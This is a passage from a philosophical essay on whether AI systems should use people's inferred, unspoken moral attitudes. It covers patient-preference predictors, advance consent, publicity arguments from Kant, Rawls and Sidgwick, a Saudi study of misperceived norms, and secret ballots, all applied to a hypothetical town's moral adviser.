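Marchegiani argues that a P4 is either unnecessary or unhelpful. If the patient's messages show what she would want, relatives and doctors would do better to read them. If the messages don't show it, the model will still produce a plausible answer from patterns in other people's text, and the family may take it for the patient's own view. That mistake would be more likely if the answer were written in the patient's own style, for example as a plea to be let go.

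Her main example is Alice, who has severe brain damage after a car crash and will be completely paralysed if life support saves her. Alice left no directive. For most of her life she belonged to a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support in such cases, and she often said she agreed. More recently she told a close friend that she was having doubts, but she kept repeating the old view to her family because she feared their judgement. A model fine-tuned on all her messages would probably give the most weight to the view she expressed most often and predict that she wants life support.

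Alice's doubts are a suppressed attitude, like Chen's dissent. The prediction goes wrong because people who hide a view leave many traces of the view they profess. Marchegiani proposes a search tool, the Patient Preference Retriever, which would find relevant messages on both sides and show them word for word, with their dates and sources. Alice's relatives and doctors could see that her doubts were recent and that she had confided them to someone she trusted.

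The dilemma is less strict than it appears, because there are many small clues between an explicit statement and no evidence at all, such as how a patient spoke about a dying friend or handled an earlier illness. Each clue may prove little alone, but a model might combine them better than a tired relative could. Marchegiani allows that a P4 might be more accurate than her tool, but thinks it would have to be much more accurate to make up for being harder to check. A system could also both predict a patient's wishes and point to evidence for them. Earp and colleagues describe a P4 that supports its prediction by citing a dated email, which the family could look up.

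Retrieval can expose attitudes that a patient has hidden. To follow Alice's wishes about treatment, the tool would show her family messages she had kept from them. Marchegiani acknowledges that showing the evidence increases the intrusion, and suggests that someone bound by confidentiality could review the results first. That person could tell the doctors what Alice probably wanted without showing her relatives why, though the relatives might well demand a reason.

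### Consent in advance

Several of these objections weaken if the patient takes part before she loses capacity. Diaz Milian and Bhattacharyya, in *Beyond presumed autonomy*, accept Annoni's criticism of the P4 and propose combining the P4 with a living will, a type of advance directive. People would formally consent to using a P4 while still competent, and then confirm that the resulting living will fitted their values. Earp and colleagues favour a similar idea from other commentators, in which a P4 drafts a directive for the person to correct.

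Suppose Ana's mother does this two years before her stroke. She lets the system read her emails but not her diary. It drafts a statement that she would refuse a feeding tube if she could no longer recognise her family, and another that she would refuse all injections. She considers the first and decides it is right. She has always been terrified of needles but would not want to die because of that fear, so she strikes out the second. She signs the corrected version.

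The statement about the feeding tube started as an inference and is now close to an avowal. Ana's mother answered by considering whether she would want to live that way, which is how Moran thinks people avow attitudes. The statement also meets Annoni's requirement, because signing it is an act of self-determination.

Earp and colleagues agree with the philosopher Ben Schwan that a P4 should aim at people's deeper values and not at every choice they would make. They give a morbid fear of needles as an example of what to leave out. A model working alone could only estimate which reactions a patient disowns. Ana's mother's correction about injections also solves this problem, because she can say which reactions Ana disowns.

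A patient's advance consent gives weaker support for predictions about questions she never considered. If doctors ask the system about a treatment that did not exist when she signed, she has authorised the method but not the answer. Her consent is then more like appointing a trusted relative to decide for her than like stating a wish. The doctors have a reason to follow the prediction because she chose this way of settling what she could not foresee, but the prediction is still an inference.

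Her signature is also weaker evidence of her wishes if she simply approved whatever the system wrote. A tired patient might defer to a fluent draft, as some people who chatted with Day may have deferred to the model's explanations. A hospital could guard against this by asking her to answer a few of the questions herself before showing her the draft.

A practical objection is that anyone willing to do all this could write a directive instead, which is why Marchegiani considers directives the best option. Earp and colleagues reply that decades of campaigns have had limited success in persuading people to write them, and that correcting a draft may be easier than writing a directive from scratch.

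### From patients to moral attitudes

Defenders of acting on a patient's predicted wishes start from the fact that nobody can ask her. The developers of the town's adviser can ask Ana, in private if necessary, but she has chosen to say nothing. Most patients without a directive have not made that choice, and may just never have got round to writing one. Under the rule that Earp and colleagues use to defend the P4, Ana's decision to say nothing would take priority over a prediction of what she thinks.

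Doctors also can't avoid deciding. Leaving the tube out is a decision about Ana's mother, and if they ignore the mother's values, they must rely on someone else's idea of what is good for her. The adviser also has to give some answer when a woman asks whether she must take in her mother, but it doesn't need Ana's private opinion to do so. It could report what the town expects, or describe the woman's choices and what each would involve.

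Advance consent would also work for some of the residents. Developers could ask permission before reading anyone's messages, show each volunteer a draft of the moral views they had inferred, and use only what the volunteer confirmed. Ben would strike out his feeling about old people, as Ana's mother struck out her fear of needles. Dina could decide whether she accepts the pattern in her advice. Chen might agree if he trusted the developers to keep his name out of it. Ana would probably decline, and the developers would then have to leave her opinion out, since asking would be pointless if they counted it anyway.

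Even a signed statement would justify less in the town than it does in the hospital. A patient's wish about a feeding tube has special authority because the treatment is hers, and she suffers most of the harm if her values are mistaken. Ana's view of what children owe their parents has no such authority over the woman who consults the adviser. If Ana let the developers use her view, she could no longer complain that they had counted it without asking. But they would still need a reason to let it influence advice to someone else, who could fairly ask whether the view is right.

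Sharadin's worry about changing preferences is more serious for the adviser than for the P4, because residents would consult the adviser for years. If it told them that the duty was weaker than everyone said, some would come to agree. Developers who then estimated the town's opinion again would partly be measuring the adviser's influence. Repeated updates of this kind could move the town's opinion far from what anyone there thought at the start.

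An unspoken moral attitude can be a good guide to how to treat the person who holds it. Suppose Ana's mother recovers enough to leave hospital but not enough to say where she wants to live. Her letters suggest that she never wanted to depend on her daughter, although she always said she agreed with the town's rule. That would be a reason to look for a care home for her, but it would not be a reason for the adviser to recommend one to another family.

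## Whether respect for silence is a reason to align AI with avowed norms

The adviser still has to tell the other family something. If it cannot use the private views of Ana or her mother, the obvious alternative is to go by what residents openly expect of one another. On this view, Ana's silence would be a reason both to leave her opinion alone and to align the adviser with the avowed norm.

### The argument in premises

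The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People have a claim to decide which moral views they answer for in public.
2. An AI system that guides shared life works as a public standard.
3. Developers who build unavowed attitudes into such a system give those attitudes public force, although nobody has stood behind them.
4. Developers therefore have some reason, which other considerations can outweigh, to prefer norms that people avow.

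The claim about answering for one's views rests on the idea that avowing a view commits the speaker to defending it. The claim is limited, since Ana can demand that nobody submit her opinion on her behalf, but not that nobody else argue for it.

Whether an AI system works as a public standard depends on how people use it. One private chatbot among dozens doesn't set a standard for anyone. The town's adviser comes much closer to setting one, because the council provides it, everyone can consult it, and a man who wants his sister to take in their father can show her its answer. If it told 200 families a year that the duty was weak, people would probably begin to expect less of one another.

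The third premise would be false if the council announced that the adviser would give the duty less weight and explained why at a public meeting. Councillors would then stand behind the new standard, even if private opinion had prompted it. The premise applies when a standard changes and there is nobody to question about it. A woman whose neighbours tell her that she must take her mother in can ask them why, but she has nobody to ask if the adviser plays down the duty because a model estimated that 30% of residents don't believe in it.

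The argument also doesn't show that the avowed norm should set the standard, even if unavowed attitudes should not. The adviser could leave the moral question open, or the council could ask residents what they think. The argument therefore needs reasons to think that public standards require open acceptance and that what people avow is worth following.

### Publicity in Kant, Rawls and Sidgwick

In his 1795 essay *Perpetual Peace*, Immanuel Kant wrote that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim (the principle behind it) is "incompatible with publicity". One of his examples is a large state that plans to annex a small one whose territory divides its own. If it announced this principle, the smaller states would unite against it, and Kant took the need for secrecy as a sign of injustice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains that a maxim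 can pass this test and still be wrong.

Suppose the developers' maxim is to learn from residents' messages what they won't say aloud, and to adjust the town's moral advice to match. If the developers announced this, Chen would stop asking about care homes and many others would be more careful about what they wrote, so the maxim would be self-defeating.

However, self-defeat does not always show injustice. If police announced the date of a raid on the mafia, they would find nobody there, but that doesn't make the raid unjust. The philosopher David Luban suggests that self-defeat counts against a maxim only if people frustrate it at least partly on morally justifiable grounds. The mafiosi have no such grounds for hiding, but Chen does have grounds for watching his words, because he would be guarding an opinion that nobody had asked him for.

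The result also depends on how generally the developers state their maxim. They could publicize "Use research on local opinion to improve advice" without changing what anyone writes. Kant gave no rule for choosing the level of generality, so developers could pass his test by describing their work vaguely enough.

Brad Hooker argues in *Publicity in morality* (2010) for a publicity requirement, under which a moral rule must be suitable for people to acknowledge openly, teach to their children and use to justify their behaviour to others. Ana's opinion easily meets this requirement, since parents could teach that grown children owe them care but not a bedroom. Ben's feeling does not, because he could hardly justify ignoring an old man by telling him that old people's wishes count for less. The requirement excludes attitudes that people could not defend in public, but an attitude can meet it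 even if nobody has yet defended it.

John Rawls, the political philosopher most associated with publicity today, held that people should justify the use of political power with reasons they can reasonably expect all free and equal citizens to endorse. For example, a Christian may follow her religious beliefs about abortion in her own life, but should not rely on them in arguing against a legal right to it. In *Publicity and Privacy*, Müller (2024) does not think Kant's test leads directly to Rawls's doctrine, but thinks both connect liberalism to publicity. He describes liberalism as the view that citizens should take part in politics on the basis of "publicly avowable reasons".

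Inferred attitudes have trouble meeting this demand because they come without reasons. The estimate that 300 residents reject the rule does not show whether they object to the burden on daughters, to the loss of parents' independence, or to having old people in the house. Nobody else can judge whether a reason is acceptable until somebody gives it. But people can have a reason that they could acceptably avow, even if nobody has avowed it yet. Rawls's doctrine would allow a councillor to argue for Ana's view. It might also count against the professed rule if residents could defend that rule only by appealing to their religion.

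Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, thought morality sometimes requires secrecy. Utilitarians judge actions by how much they add to overall happiness, and Sidgwick believed some actions add to it only if few people know about them. He thought a society can openly accept that anyone may stay unmarried, because most people will want to marry anyway, but can't openly accept that people may lie if they like, because the feeling against lying would then fade. Sidgwick concluded that it may be right to do or privately recommend what it would be wrong to advocate openly, and that utilitarians should keep this conclusion fairly quiet too.

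A developer who agreed with Sidgwick might have the adviser quietly excuse exhausted women from the duty while the council went on praising the rule so that other families would keep it. Sidgwick still has defenders, including de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2010) in *Secrecy in consequentialism*. Similarly, Eggleston (2013) argues in *Rejecting the Publicity Condition* that the usual arguments for a publicity condition on moral theories fail.

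Even if they are right about moral theories, secrecy is a poor fit for an adviser. The woman would tell her sister what it had said, and the two could compare answers. The plan also assumes that the developers have better judgment than the residents they hide it from. Luban makes a similar point about governments, whose leaders may be no wiser than the people they lead. And Sidgwick's argument would favour whatever advice did the most good, which might differ from both what residents say and what they think.

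### Goodin's case for filtering preferences

The political philosopher Robert Goodin proposes "laundering preferences" to keep indefensible attitudes out of collective decisions. He contrasts two kinds of filter in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy* (1995). An output filter blocks certain results no matter how many people want them, as constitutional rights do. An input filter keeps certain preferences from counting at all.

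In the town, an output filter might stop the adviser from recommending that a family neglect an old person, but Ben's feeling could still affect less drastic advice, such as whether to ask an old man where he wants to live. An input filter would leave the feeling out of the data. Goodin prefers input filters because he thinks a government that counts degrading preferences has already shown people disrespect, even if those preferences never change its decisions.

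He finds several reasons for such filters in people's own preferences. Ben would prefer not to have his feeling about old people, so leaving it out follows his own ranking of his desires. People may also agree to give up their wishes to meddle in others' lives if everyone else does the same.

Goodin argues that people filter their own preferences when they make decisions together, because some arguments that carry weight in private can't be made in public. He cites anthropologists' reports from Thai villages, where people often voted on public works differently from how they had said they would. As the villagers discussed the projects, community-oriented values had become more important. If people have separate preferences for private life and public decisions, what a resident says at a town meeting may be her view as a citizen rather than a way to hide her real opinion.

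The political theorist Jon Elster writes of "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". Politicians who want to hide their self-interest have to talk about fairness, their audience then expects them to be consistent, and they may come to believe what they say. The evidence on whether an audience has this effect is mixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes research by Nina Eliasoph on activists and by Daniel Naurin on industry lobbyists in the European Union, which found that both groups appealed to self-interest more in public than in private.

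Goodin's argument gives developers a good reason to prefer what Ben says at a meeting to what he clicks when he is tired. It gives them much less reason to filter out Ana's and Chen's dissent, which is not degrading and which neither of them wants to be rid of. Chen would defend his opinion at a meeting if people did not penalise those who voice it, so a filter that removed it for being unspoken would exclude it because of those penalties.

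Developers would also have to decide which influences to remove. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that methods of laundering preferences depend on moral judgements from outside the data. If the town's developers wanted to remove the effects of social pressure, they would have to decide whether pressure includes a neighbour's disappointment or only something like a threat to stop shopping at Chen's.

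### Norms that people negotiate

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that developers align each AI system with standards for its role that everyone with a stake in the system has negotiated and agreed on. Self-driving cars would follow the rules of the road, for example, and AI assistants would avoid harmful language. People with very different values can sometimes agree on such limited rules, and a system that follows them doesn't have to infer everyone's preferences. On the more demanding account of fairness that the paper favours, developers should be able to justify the standards to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject.

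This supports the argument from silence better than Kant or Rawls does, because it treats agreement between actual people as an important source of standards. It might also change what the town has to agree on, since residents who will never agree on whether a daughter must take in her mother might agree on how a public adviser should answer her. They could have it explain what most families expect, what the law requires and what help is available, and leave the decision to her. Residents could accept this without giving up their belief in the duty or revealing that they reject it.

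However, the proposal does not always favour avowed norms, because where people have reached no agreement, it allows developers to use norms that people would hypothetically agree on. To work out what Chen would agree to, developers would need some idea of what he thinks, which could lead them back to inferring his opinion. They could limit this by considering the reasons people in his position might have, without trying to find out which are his.

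The paper also warns that many social norms are oppressive, and calls for political and economic conditions in which people can agree freely and fairly. It suggests that developers should sometimes give more weight to the people most directly affected by a harm, who also tend to know more about it. In the town, these people would include the daughters who do most of the caring and the parents who depend on them. Even if everyone recites a rule, it may not be a fair agreement, especially if some people are afraid not to recite it.

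### When people avow a norm under pressure

Preference falsification and pluralistic ignorance can each sustain a norm after many people have stopped wanting it. In preference falsification, people like Chen publicly support the rule, which discourages other dissenters from speaking. Pluralistic ignorance can sustain a norm without any threat. People who misjudge what others do or think may conform just to feel normal, and their conformity gives others the same false impression.

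Ross and Wang argue that researchers often blur this distinction, which matters because a norm that depends on falsification can collapse suddenly. A few people who care unusually about sincerity speak up, others see that dissent has become safer, and eventually most people have more to lose by pretending than by speaking. Ross and Wang mention Ireland, which within one generation went from deferring to the Catholic Church's official values to being one of the most secular and liberal societies in the world.

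Pluralistic ignorance usually fades gradually, as people come across accurate information, unless a source that almost everyone trusts corrects them all at once. By 2018, binge drinking among American college students had slowly declined along with students' estimates of how common it was, but the estimates were still inaccurate.

A norm can also survive because people come to believe what they have been pretending to believe. According to Ross and Wang, Kuran thinks this sometimes happens to people who falsify their preferences. If the adviser kept repeating the rule to Chen, he might eventually accept it.

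Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, tested the effect of correcting mistaken beliefs about a norm in Saudi Arabia. In a 2018 national survey of young married men there, only 4% said their wife worked outside the home. Husbands commonly made the final decision on whether their wives took jobs.

The researchers recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and divided them into sessions of 30 men from the same area. On average, each man knew about half of the others in his session. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers then offered the men a reward for correctly guessing how many others in their session had agreed. About three-quarters guessed too low.

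A randomly chosen half of the men learned the true number. All the men then chose between an online gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching app. The researchers phoned them three to five months later to ask what their wives had done since.

In a separate experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women a choice between a day's work phoning people from home and similar work interviewing people in malls for 20% more pay. Before choosing, a randomly chosen group of them learned that 82% of the young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. The right-hand column adds the measured effects to the figures for people who received no correction.

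| Outcome | Without the correction | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Husband signed his wife up for the app | 23% | 32% |
| Wife later applied for a job outside the home | 6% | 16% |
| Wife later had an interview for such a job | 1% | 6% |
| Woman chose the survey job outside the home | 18% | 33% |
| Woman turned up for the survey job outside the home | 15% | 26% |

The increase in sign-ups for the app came from men who had underestimated the others' support. More wives also had jobs outside the home after the correction, but the study was too small to rule out chance. Husbands reported whether their wives had applied and interviewed for jobs, while the company's records showed which women had turned up for work.

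*Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely replicated the finding that people underestimate support for women's work. The patterns differed markedly for questions about how women's work affects the family. Developers therefore could not assume that people who misjudge their neighbours' opinions on one question misjudge them the same way on a related one.

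An adviser that told women in Riyadh that most men disapproved of women working would have repeated a common mistake. Bursztyn and colleagues also found that many men rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives, and that these men misjudged other men's views by much more than those who discussed it often. In the town, Ana's silence may likewise help mislead her neighbours about how common dissent is, and Chen is one of the people this harms.

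The town differs from the Saudi case because 700 of its 1,000 adults sincerely believe in the rule. Men in Riyadh learned from the correction that most of their neighbours agreed with them. Chen would learn that he wasn't alone, but also that most of his customers really did disapprove of his opinion.

Deferring to the avowed norm would strengthen the pressure that silenced Chen, because an adviser that everyone consults would add an official voice to the public support that already makes dissent risky for him. The argument from silence rests on people's claim to decide which views they answer for, but Chen's customers have largely made that decision for him. Respecting his claim means not exposing him, but it doesn't require taking his words as support for the rule.

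The developers can't treat Chen differently from Ana because they can't reliably tell which of them is afraid. Counting all the hidden dissent would include Ana's opinion without her permission, while counting none of it would leave Chen with no influence. Ana loses little if nobody can trace her contribution, but Chen has to live with the pressure every day. So where fear explains much of the silence, respect for silence is only a weak reason to prefer avowed norms.

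### People who never professed the rule

The woman who asks about her mother may have moved to the town last year and never mentioned filial duty. Her mother may not want to live with her. The residents who profess the rule have committed themselves to it, but they have not committed either woman. Appeals to public opinion have often ignored such people. Müller notes that nineteenth-century liberal elites wanted to govern with public opinion but excluded many people from politics for having too little education or property.

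A defender of avowed norms can reply that avowing a norm makes people accountable for it, even to those who never agreed with it. The newcomer can ask her neighbours to justify the rule, or point out that they don't follow it themselves. She couldn't do this with an estimate of what unnamed people privately think. This is an advantage of avowed norms, but it doesn't give the neighbours authority over her. It is a reason for an adviser to tell her what they will probably expect, but not to tell her she has to do it.

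Leaving out Ana's dissent also doesn't justify counting her as a supporter. If developers ignored her opinion and then described the town as unanimous, they would be counting her on the side she rejects. Ana does say the customary words, but they are a conventional courtesy, and the developers have no more reason to treat them as her considered opinion than to treat "pleased to meet you" as a report of pleasure.

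Respecting Ana's silence therefore means leaving her view out of the count. The adviser could truthfully say that residents profess the rule, but not that they all believe in it. Her silence gives developers a reason not to use her opinion, but no reason to think the rule is right. Support for the rule has to come from residents who sincerely accept and are willing to defend it.

### Asking under protection

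The council could ask residents in a secret ballot or the coin survey instead of inferring their opinions or relying on what they say in public. Chen could register his dissent safely, and Ana could leave her paper blank. The developers would no longer have to work out why Chen and Ana were silent, since both could decide whether to contribute.

Bursztyn and colleagues also learned what the Saudi men thought by asking them. In the national survey of about 1,500 men, they gave half the participants the extra protection of a list experiment. They estimated support for women working at 80% with the list experiment, close to the 82% they found by asking directly. The men were apparently willing to give their opinion in an ordinary anonymous survey.

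In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill argues that people should generally vote in the open. He accepts that secrecy is sometimes justified, but calls such cases in politics "the exception, not the rule". Lever (2007), in *Mill and the Secret Ballot*, traces this position to Mill's belief that voting is a trust, not a right. Mill thought that voters have power over others and must use it for the public good, so he wanted them to vote "under the eye and criticism of the public". That public included people who could not vote, such as women at the time.

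Mill's argument applies to a ballot about the adviser, because residents would be deciding what it tells other people. A man voting in secret might vote to keep the duty strong because he expects his sister to perform it. He might reconsider if he had to explain his vote to her. Mill thought such scrutiny was especially valuable for people who disagree with the majority, because it obliges them to have good grounds for their opinion.

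Chen would need good grounds and would probably lose customers anyway, while neighbours who repeated the rule would need none. Mill conceded that secrecy may be the lesser evil where powerful individuals can coerce many voters. But he believed this danger was declining in England, and he worried more about voters' own selfish interests. His concession fits employers and landlords better than Chen's customers, who are part of the public whose criticism Mill relied on to improve people's votes.

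Others in the nineteenth-century debate disagreed with Mill. His father, James Mill, also regarded voting as a trust but saw no harm in secret voting. Jeremy Bentham thought secrecy generally suitable for elections, because publicity could expose voters to private interests opposed to the public good.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds two arguments for keeping ballots secret even where there is little coercion. Coercion is likely to do the most harm to people who depend most on others. It could also increase later, when it might be too late to bring secrecy back. In 1990 Geoffrey Brennan and Philip Pettit revived Mill's case for open voting, arguing that it encourages people to vote for the common good, especially in large and pluralistic electorates. Open voting is therefore poorly suited to a small town where everyone professes the same rule and knows the shopkeeper.

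Secrecy also has a justification that does not depend on intimidation. Ana has nothing to fear from her friends, but she might be willing to contribute to a decision without wanting her moral opinions discussed. In an open vote, she would have to choose between contributing and keeping her opinions private.

A secret ballot can change a norm, sometimes for the worse. Ross and Wang cite research on Donald Trump's first election as US president. On their account, anonymous ballots let people express opinions against immigration, feminism and diversity that they would otherwise have hidden, and the result showed them that such opinions were common enough to voice openly. In the town, a ballot would protect Chen, but it would equally protect someone who shared Ben's feeling about old people without being ashamed of it.

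The ballot answers the complaint about permission because it counts only opinions that people chose to give, but it provides no one to defend the resulting standard. Suppose 300 residents vote against the rule, and the adviser starts telling people that the duty is open to question. A man uses this answer to justify refusing to help with his father, and his sister wants to know why the duty should count for less. The ballots contain no reasons. Some dissenters may have wanted to protect exhausted daughters, and others may just find old people a nuisance. Mill was right that secret voting lets people exercise power without explaining themselves, even though open voting would be the wrong remedy here.

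The council could combine secrecy with public debate. Bentham described the Permanent Council in late eighteenth-century Poland, which held an open vote and then a secret one on the same question. Elster recommends that people drafting a constitution meet both in closed committees, where they can talk seriously, and in a public assembly, where any deals they made must withstand scrutiny.

The town council could hold a secret ballot, publish the total, and then propose a standard for the adviser at an open meeting. Councillors could argue that a daughter's health limits what she owes her parents, without any dissenter having to come forward. The councillors would then have publicly defended the standard, and they would have to answer questions about it and could lose the next election over it. If no councillor was willing to defend a standard publicly, the adviser could still report both the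 rule that residents profess and the ballot result, without endorsing either.

How far the objections and the reason for avowed norms apply depends on why an attitude is unavowed:

| Attitude | Privacy objection to inferring it | Autonomy objection to building it into the adviser | Reason to prefer the avowed norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved (Ana) | Applies, because she chose to keep her opinion to herself | Applies, because she has not offered it for public use | Applies to leaving out her dissent, but does not justify counting her as a supporter of the rule |
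| Suppressed (Chen) | Applies, especially if the result could reach his customers | Weak, because he accepts the view and would profess it if he felt safe, though he may want to decide for himself whether it counts | Mostly fails, because his public statements reflect the pressure on him |
| Disowned (Ben) | Applies to finding out his feeling, but less clearly to judging his character | Strong, because he has considered the attitude and rejected it | Strong, because he stands by what he avows |
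| Unnoticed (Dina) | Weak for advice she gave openly, stronger for private messages | Applies at least until she has had a chance to accept or reject the pattern | Applies, because she sincerely avows that sons and daughters share the duty equally |
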